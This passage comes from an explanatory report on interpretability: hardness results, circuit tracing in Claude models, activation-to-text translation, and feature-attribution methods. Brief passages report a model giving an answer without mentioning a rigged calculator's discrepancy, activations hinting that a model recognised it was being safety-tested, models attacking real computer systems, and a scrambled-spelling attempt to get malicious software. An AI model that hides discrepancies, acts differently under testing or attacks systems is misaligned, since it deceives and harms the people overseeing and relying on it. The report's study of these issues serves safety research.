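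"Easy" and "hard" mean the same as before. A "very hard" problem would probably still take exponentially long in the worst case even if a computer could solve every merely hard problem in one step.

Linear models make the first three questions easy because each feature has a fixed weight. A program can rank the features by how strongly they support the decision. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it adds features in that order, strongest first, until the remaining ones could no longer reverse the result. This doesn't work for a network, where a feature's effect can change direction.

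Networks are hard to analyse because they can compute any logical formula. For yes-or-no inputs, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the unit h₂ from the fraud example, computes "x₁ and x₂". Combining such units gives larger formulas. A method that could quickly answer these questions for every network could therefore also solve famous hard problems in logic.

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extended the results to statements such as "even if you had also had a foreign phone number, you would have got the loan". The task is to find the largest number of features that can change without affecting the decision. This is easy for linear models and decision diagrams but hard for neural networks, and the same is true of finding the smallest change that reverses the decision.

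Barceló, Monet and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change to an input that alters the network's decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. Their result limits the precision of the weights and relies on a further widely used assumption.

### Whether k-NN is really easier

With yes-or-no features and k of 3 or more, k-NN is in the same difficulty class as a neural network for all three questions that both papers studied. The comparison is fair in that both papers define the questions the same way. Both count how many features have to change and require a sufficient reason to hold for every combination of the remaining features.

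The theorems only describe how computing time grows with the size of the classifier, meaning a network's weights and biases or the cases that k-NN stores. So they don't show that a particular network and a particular k-NN classifier trained on the same loans would take equally long to analyse.

k-NN has a clearer advantage with the Euclidean distance, since finding the closest counterfactual and checking a sufficient reason are then easy for a fixed k. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that a closely related problem is hard for ReLU networks with numerical inputs. Their problem was to find out whether any input within a given range leads to a given kind of output.

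### What the hardness results leave open

As with k-NN, many real cases are easier than the theorems' worst case. Katz and colleagues developed a solver for neural networks and used it to prove properties of an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each of the system's networks had only 300 inner units, far fewer than DINOv3, but the worst-case result alone would have suggested that even networks this small might be too hard to analyse.

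Computational hardness is also a poor measure of whether people can understand a classifier. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, which most people consider transparent. Counting the inputs that a linear model classifies as positive is very hard, although a program can quickly estimate the number. For neural networks, no program can quickly produce even a reliable estimate under standard assumptions. A computer can also easily find an answer that is useless to a person, such as a sufficient reason made up of 500 pixels.

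Barceló, Monet and colleagues call for an analysis that depends less on the worst case, and they don't present their measure as the definitive meaning of interpretability. Their results show that no known method can quickly find these explanations for every possible network, but a particular decision may still have a short explanation that a program can find.

### The weights are open to inspection

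Anyone can download DINOv3 and look at every weight, whereas COMPAS is secret. *CanViT* (2026) used five of the smaller DINOv3 models to train its own linear classifiers, which were at least as accurate as the best official results. A defender of networks could therefore object that a network with public weights is not a black box.

Access is certainly valuable. An auditor with the weights can change an input and see whether the answer changes, or switch off a unit and measure the effect. The weights can also reveal differences that the answers don't. For example, this network flags exactly the same four applications as the earlier one:

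g₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

score = g₁ + g₂

The earlier network counts the foreign details and makes an exception if there are two. This one checks separately for a foreign address with a domestic phone number and for the reverse. Both give the same outputs for the four applications, but their weights show that they work differently. A faithful account of the internal computation therefore has to depend on the weights.

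But a large weight is not necessarily important. If the bank multiplied both weights leading into g₁ by 10 and divided the weight leading out of it by 10, the network would give the same answers. You also can't tell what a unit does from its position, because a layer of 100 units can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways that all produce the same answers.

In the fraud example, a person can work out what each unit does because there are only two units and the inputs have names. In DINOv3, most layers take unnamed numbers from earlier layers as inputs. The weights specify exactly how to combine these numbers, but not what they represent.

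A weight is the result of many small adjustments during training, and its effect depends on the weights around it, so a person cannot read it by itself the way a loan officer can read a stored loan. Researchers need additional tools to turn billions of weights into steps that a person would recognise, and they have to check that those tools describe the network correctly.

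## How far can the computation inside a network be traced?

The network in the fraud example was readable because each of its two units had a clear task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, look for similarly clear parts in networks with billions of weights. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method for following the steps behind a single answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from 2024.

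A language model is a classifier with a very large number of classes. It receives a text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It contains two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. The other layers, which are much like those in the fraud example, process each position separately. Circuit tracing replaces only this second kind.

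### A more readable substitute

The original units often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They call these units features. This report uses the term internal features to distinguish them from input features such as income.

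The transcoder calculates how active each internal feature is from the network's own numbers at that layer. An internal feature can then contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. For the third layer, the transcoder's estimate of the original output is:

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here a₁ lists the activity of the internal features in layer 1, and D₁₃ is a table of weights from those features to the output of layer 3. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimates and the original outputs, plus a penalty for having many active features. Without the penalty, the transcoder could spread each concept over many units, as the original network does. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million internal features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

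When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the original layers of a smaller research model with a substitute of this kind, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about half of the test cases. They had left out the easiest predictions, and including them would probably have raised the figure.

To study a single prompt, they therefore correct the substitute by adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes", and copying the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

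### Drawing the graph

In the corrected version, the input to each internal feature is a simple sum, so the researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are mainly active internal features, and each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another. This contribution is the first node's activity multiplied by a weight.

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activity of 4, and its weight to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.5. It contributes 2. If a feature for capitals contributes 1.2 and an error node 0.8, the total is 4, and Texas supplied half of it. This is as easy to read as the linear model for loans, except that a fifth of the total comes from an error node, which nobody can interpret. (These numbers are invented.)

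Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning program removes the nodes with the least influence on the answer, counting both direct influence and influence through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues show what this pruning loses for a prompt about an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph accounts for. A graph small enough to understand at a glance leaves out much of what the substitute model computed.

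People do much of the remaining work, labelling each internal feature by reading texts in which it is active and then grouping features that play the same part. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, which they call labour-intensive, but none of the methods they tried was good enough. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of work.

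### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first identified the state and then its capital.

The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for naming a capital, then activated features that promote "Austin". The shortcut led to "Austin" without going through Texas.

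The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers then tested the two-step route in the original model. They suppressed or replaced groups of internal features and looked at what the model wrote.

| Change to the model's internal activity | Continuation |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that are not capitals |
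| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

The last result is the most convincing, because the two-step account predicts one particular wrong answer and the model gave it. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects. But the experiment doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes when nobody interferes with the model.

In a second case, the experimental results match the traced computation less closely. Ameisen and colleagues report that the model adds 36 and 59 by computing the last digit along one path and the approximate size of the sum along another. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

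### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One large gap is that the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because an internal feature marked B as the correct option. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the step that most needs explaining.

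Error nodes can also hide everything that led to a decision. In one test, the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may give an answer because something suppressed a feature that would have prevented it.

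Features are also hard to label accurately. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model continues with "during" and found no internal feature that was active in all twelve. A feature that appears to stand for saying "during" may stand for something narrower, and larger transcoders seem to make this problem worse.

Finally, the substitute can reach the right output by different steps from the original. The corrected substitute agrees with the original on the prompt because the researchers made it agree, so the agreement is no evidence that the steps are the same. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies here too. Ameisen and colleagues tested the substitute by making the same change to both networks and comparing the effects, on a scale where 1 means that the effects point in the same direction. One layer after the change, the score was about 0.8, but the differences grew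 considerably over later layers, and the substitute could get the size of the effects badly wrong.

### Can a convincing trace be wrong?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Several popular methods, including ones that extract sparse internal features and even some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against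 specific alternatives.

The Dallas case passes part of this test. A memorised sentence, the obvious alternative explanation, wouldn't explain why California features lead to "Sacramento", and a random network could not have named Sacramento at all. However, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried their interventions at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This selection makes a result look stronger than it is, although it is unlikely to produce the correct capital of California by chance. There is more reason to doubt weaker claims about individual arrows in a graph.

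Other researchers question whether the substitute is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the original units are mostly understandable. He helped find some early examples of units with unrelated meanings and now believes that the field, himself included, misread them. He estimates that about 90% of the units in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. By contrast, two teams that examined language models in 2023 could make sense of hardly any units.

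Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder features much easier to interpret than the original units, even after ignoring the units' weak activity. Cammarata would reply that better tools make the units readable. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether Goodfire's findings apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

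If Cammarata is right, researchers could draw graphs from the network's original units, without worrying that a substitute model might compute by different steps. They would still have to explain attention and condense thousands of small contributions into something a person can follow.

Outsiders can now check some of this. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws attribution graphs for models with public weights. Its developers, who worked with the outside group Decode Research, used it to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. This extends the method to another company's model, but it isn't a fully independent replication because the project was part of an Anthropic programme.

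### Translating internal activity into text

Some newer tools describe a network's internal activity in ordinary language instead of building a graph. *LatentQA*, for instance, trains one language model to answer open-ended questions about the activity inside another. This training needs examples with known answers, which are hard to get because, as Anthropic explains, nobody knows what the activity encodes.

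*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses reconstruction in place of the known answers. One copy of the model receives the numbers from one layer at one token and writes a few paragraphs about them. A second copy receives only that text and attempts to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the first copy for texts that make the reconstruction accurate. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is equivalent to always guessing the average and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

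When the researchers paraphrased the texts or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code that only looks like English, which the two copies could in principle have developed.

Researchers have already used these translations to solve problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The translations showed that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language long before it began to answer. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had a question translated into English but an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

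However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts contain false statements at "a substantial rate", which more training did not reduce. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore read the texts for repeated themes.

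Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the translations describe something that affects the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when completing a rhyme about a carrot, activated features for "rabbit" before it began the line ending in that word. The team found signs of the same plan in Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the translation to fit "mouse", turned the edited text back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The experiment supports the earlier finding with another method and a newer model, though both studies come from the same company.

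In another case, the researchers combined translation with an attribution graph. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The graph supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". Either method can be wrong, but their results are more convincing when they agree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the quick translation to form a hypothesis, then testing it with a slower method.

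The measured error rates cover only statements about the text the model had read, which anyone can check against that text. Statements about what the model was working out can't be checked this way, though the researchers could test some of them indirectly. For example, translations mentioned a safety test more often when the model really was in one, and less often when the researchers made the test more realistic. But a translator that is often wrong about the text may be wrong as often about the model's computation.

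Simpler tools read out single concepts at the middle layers, which is enough to spot an intermediate step such as "Texas". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version of one such tool finds these steps more reliably than its predecessors, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

### Research teams change their aims

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining networks by taking them apart, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less about how they reached an answer. Another is that models have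 misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including attacks on real computer systems.

Lindsey thinks translating a network's internal activity into text is a tractable problem, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said the team no longer aimed for complete understanding and would judge methods by whether they help with measurable tasks. He cited a case where directly adjusting a model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

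How much this matters depends on what the trace is for. An engineer who wants to know why a model ignored a calculator can use a partial trace, because she can test the suggested cause and fix it. Even an unreliable description can lead to the right fault, as it did with the Russian answers. A court or regulator that wants the reasons for a decision also has to know that the trace omits nothing important, and none of these methods can guarantee that. A partial trace may even do harm if people see a neat diagram and stop looking. For example, a graph that showed only the Texas route would hide the shortcut.

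### A trace compared with a vote

The bank's list of neighbours is complete and requires no extra work, while an attribution graph takes specialists hours, requires access to the weights and covers only part of the computation. Researchers can often predict which way an intervention will push the answer, but they can predict its exact effect much less often.

A trace can, however, reveal intermediate steps that a nearest-neighbour vote can't. Suppose a k-NN classifier answered the Dallas question by comparing it with stored sentences. Its neighbours might be sentences about Houston and San Antonio that end in "Austin", and listing them would explain the answer exactly. But nothing in that explanation would correspond to the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Because the classifier relies on resemblance, a similar sentence about Denver could have misled it. The trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows an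 intermediate step that could also work for other cities in Texas, which is a reason to expect correct answers about them.

A nearest-neighbour vote is better than an attribution graph at showing where an answer came from, because each neighbour is a training example. An attribution graph identifies internal features but not the training examples that produced them. For the Russian answers, the researchers had to guess what kind of example was at fault and then search for it.

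A borrower refused by a nearest-neighbour classifier can challenge a neighbour's record directly. If a network refused her because it used her address as a sign of unstable work, she could object to that step only after someone had found it, labelled it correctly and shown that it affected her result.

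## Can scores for the input features explain a network's decision?

Feature attribution methods give scores to a network's inputs, such as income or debt. A score might be written as "Debts: 0.5 towards refusal". Scoring the inputs is much quicker than tracing the network's computation.

A linear model's feature scores follow directly from its weights, but even they depend on a point of comparison, which researchers call the baseline. The linear loan model described earlier subtracts twice the debt from the income, both in thousands of euros. The applicant earns 40 and owes 10. Compared with someone who has no income and no debts, her income adds 40 points and her debts take off 20. Compared with the five stored borrowers' average income of 43.8 and average debt of 9.2, her income takes off 3.8 points and her debts take off 1.6. Both pairs of scores are correct, but income looks like her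 strength with the first baseline and her main weakness with the second.

A network has no single weight for each feature, so attribution methods also differ in how they measure a feature's effect. The fraud network from earlier shows how four common methods work. It flags an application if exactly one of two details, the address (x₁) and the phone number (x₂), is foreign:

score = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

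Suppose both details are foreign. The score is 0, so the network doesn't flag the application. If either detail were domestic, the score would be 1 and the network would flag it.

### The gradient and integrated gradients

The gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score F changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay the same. It needs no baseline. When x₁ + x₂ is above 1, the fraud network's score equals 2 − x₁ − x₂, so the gradient is −1 for each input, and making either detail slightly less foreign would raise the score. A real address is either foreign or not, but the formula also accepts values in between.

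In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out that the gradient misses features whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as income rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. For someone with an income of 2, the gradient is 0, even though her score would fall from 1 to 0 if she had no income.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline case x′ to the actual case x and averages the gradient along the way:

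IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A program can approximate the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The user chooses the baseline, which for photos is often a black image.

If the baseline for the fraud network is a wholly domestic application, (0, 0), each input's gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and −1 on the second half, where x₁ + x₂ is above 1. The average is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, so both inputs get a score of 0. If the baseline is instead (1, 0), an application with a foreign address and a domestic phone number, the address gets 0 and the phone number gets −1.

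Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that satisfies certain reasonable axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that integrated gradients is unique under each of four different sets of axioms. Such proofs are useful, but they can't show that the axioms suit a user's question.

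### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works for any classifier and needs no access to its weights. It switches some of a case's features off at random, runs the classifier on many such altered cases, and fits a simple linear model g to the results by minimising:

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the classifier's score for an altered case z, and z′ lists which features are still on. The weight π(z) is larger for cases closer to the original, and Ω(g) keeps the explanation short, for instance by limiting the number of features. The feature scores are the weights of the fitted model g. The user chooses what "off" means (for photos, LIME can grey out whole regions) and how quickly π(z) falls with distance.

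The fraud network has only four possible applications, so we can work out the fit exactly. LIME's usual weights take the form 1 for the original application, b for each application with one detail switched off, and b² for the one with both switched off. Each input then gets a score of −(1 − b)/(1 + b). For the same network, this score is −0.82 if b is 0.1, −0.33 if b is 0.5 and −0.05 if b is 0.9.

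With b = 0.5, the linear model accounts for only 20% of the weighted variation in the network's score. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a classifier is highly non-linear even near the case, and they suggest telling users how well the linear model fits. A loan officer who saw the 20% figure would know not to rely on these scores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which applies Shapley values to features instead of stored records. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes to the score:

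φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes feature i. M is the number of features, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The fraud network has two possible orders. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the effects are:

| Order | Effect of the address | Effect of the phone number |
|---|---|---|
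| Address first | 0 → 1, so +1 | 1 → 0, so −1 |
| Phone number first | 1 → 0, so −1 | 0 → 1, so +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Missing features get no credit. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score does not fall. They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if its fit uses one particular set of weights.

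However, most networks can't run with a feature missing, so the user has to choose what replaces it. The table uses values from a domestic application, whereas SHAP usually averages over the values of other people in the data. If half the applicants had foreign addresses and, independently, half had foreign phone numbers, averaging would give each input −0.25 instead of 0. An applicant's scores can therefore change when other people are added to the data.

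Correlated features make the choice harder. Suppose a network receives both income and tax paid but uses only income. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) by averaging over people who share the known values. Tax paid nearly determines income, so tax gets half the credit even though the network ignores it. For speed, they suggest assuming that the features are independent. Tax then correctly gets no credit, but the calculation runs the network on impossible inputs, such as an income of 100,000 euros with the tax due on 10,000. Without the independence assumption, race could also get a high score in a re-arrest model that ignores it, which is close to the mistake that Rudin attributes to ProPublica.

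### Why the methods disagree

| Method | What the score measures | What the user must choose | Score for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The effect of a tiny change | Nothing | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | The feature's share of the change between the baseline and the case | The baseline | 0 |
| LIME | The slope of a linear model fitted to altered cases | What "off" means, and the weights | Between −1 and 0 |
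| Shapley values | The feature's average effect over all orders | What replaces a missing feature | 0 |

All of these scores are calculated correctly, but they disagree because the methods measure different things. An applicant who saw two zeros would probably conclude that her address and phone number didn't matter, when changing either would get her application flagged. The gradient is the better guide here, while integrated gradients is better in the example where the effect of income has levelled off.

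Sometimes two methods give different scores and neither is clearly better. Suppose a lender's maximum loan is the smaller of two limits, 100,000 euros based on income and 300,000 based on the property's value. With both limits at zero as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes the whole 100,000 to the income limit, because only raising that limit would increase the loan. Shapley values attribute 50,000 to each limit, because the loan would be zero if either limit were. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example in abstract form, call preferring one result "somewhat subjective".

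A more basic problem is that one number per feature can't express an interaction. In the fraud network, the effect of a foreign address depends on the phone number, and an average over both cases is no use to anyone. An extra score for the pair would help:

F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

This shows that the score is 2 lower than the separate effects of the two details would suggest. But an image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and an interaction may involve more than two pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for some very simple functions of correlated features. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed, though the method then has to find the right groups.

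### Do heatmaps depend on what the network learned?

For photos, attribution methods usually show their scores as a heatmap of the important pixels. A heatmap may highlight a bird for reasons unrelated to the network, even if it looks convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A heatmap that explains what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

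Heatmaps from the gradient changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at one of the network's last layers to find important regions. But Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmaps however many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a network.

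In the heatmaps from integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several groups of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores became unrelated to the original almost immediately. The outline remained because the method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between each pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels always get zero and the brighter shapes in the photo show through. Someone who judged the heatmap by eye could easily miss that the scores had become meaningless.

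In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images. It used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backprop passed on these pictures, highlighting the right object for a trained network and producing a clearly different heatmap for one with random weights. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing is also limited evidence in a method's favour, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

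### How practitioners choose between explanations

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one method scored a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another scored it as a reason against.

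The researchers then compared six methods: the four described above (with SHAP in its most common form), the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of a case. One test used a network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked some defendants' features in roughly opposite orders. On photos, LIME and SHAP scored whole regions and agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

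Some of the disagreement followed a pattern on tabular data. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This makes sense because the first pair measures the effect of small changes, while the second divides the score among the features. *GRANITE* (2026) likewise attributes disagreement to how methods replace missing features and count interactions. It looks for groups of cases in which these choices make little difference, so that a user can at least find out where the methods agree.

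Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them from universities, to choose between conflicting explanations. Those who chose often gave reasons unrelated to the case, such as a method's theory or publication date (33%) or the belief that LIME and SHAP are better for tables (23%). Another 32% preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, but a faithful explanation can look wrong, as with the pneumonia model.

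Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful. These numbers are very small, but the answers suggest that data scientists lacked an accepted procedure in 2022.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large group of methods including SHAP and integrated gradients, a positive score does not reliably show that increasing a feature's value would help. People often read scores this way, for example by taking a positive score for income to mean that earning more would help.

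Suppose two networks use income as their only feature, and both give an approval score of 0.2 at an income of 0 and 0.6 at an income of 40. In the first, the approval score rises steadily with income. In the second, it peaks at an income of 30 and is falling at 40. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires income's feature score to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in both networks. For an applicant who earns 40, a small increase in income would raise her approval score in the first network and lower it in the second, but she can't tell from the 0.4 which network the bank uses.

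The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. There are two further assumptions:

- The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside that range is enough.
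- The model must come from a family flexible enough to form shapes made of straight pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

Now suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near a case, such as whether its score rises or falls with income. She applies any rule she likes to the feature's score. Sensitivity and specificity are her chances of being right about each behaviour, for the least favourable model that has it. The theorem states:

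specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the score and tosses a coin has a 50% chance of being right whichever answer is correct, which is the best possible under this limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores may still be informative about a particular network. They are exact for linear models, and knowing that a network is nearly linear can help in interpreting them. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change matters. But worst cases are not especially rare, since they also show that, for one family of simple curves, the sign of a complete and linear score mispredicts the effect of a small change for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

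They also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, all of them real. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose and whether it changed much. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the results little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

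Their remedy is to change the input and run the model again. If the score can't change too abruptly, a few runs are enough for one feature. For ten pixels that may contain a watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect the network's sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which concerns retraining. Suppose income and tax paid are so closely correlated that one network can rely on income and another, equally accurate, on tax. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one network and tax first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking, in the sense used here, can't have ties. No ranking can meet all three requirements, as shown by a four-line proof that has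 been checked with the proof assistant Lean. A bank that retrains its network every month may therefore have to give similar applicants different reasons, even if the network's accuracy never changes.

### Choosing a question and testing the answer

Defenders of attribution can accept all of this and reply that users should first decide what they want to know. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because no method is free of assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind published scores, such as the baseline. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly argues that testing an explanation's faithfulness requires first deciding what the explanation is supposed to claim.

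This is a good answer for researchers, but it is less helpful to a refused applicant, who did not choose the baseline and may not know there is one.

Another reply is to test methods where the right answer is known. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) built artificial images, tables and time series whose parts they could remove cleanly. The true importance of a part is the change in the network's score when that part is removed. They tested nine widely used methods and found that the methods had significant limitations on all three kinds of data.

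Such a test also favours methods that answer one particular question. In the fraud network, replacing either foreign detail with a domestic one raises the score from 0 to 1, so by this definition the true importance of each is 0 − 1 = −1. The gradient would pass the test perfectly. Shapley values with a domestic baseline would fail, even though they correctly measure an average over all orders.

Artificial tests can also make a method look better than it is. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that attribution methods tend to give high scores to whatever stands out in an image, whether or not it is informative. If researchers insert a bright artificial lesion into a brain scan, a method may highlight it just because it is bright. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, found that different tests seem to measure different things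 and results on one dataset may not hold on another. They recommend comparing methods again for each use.

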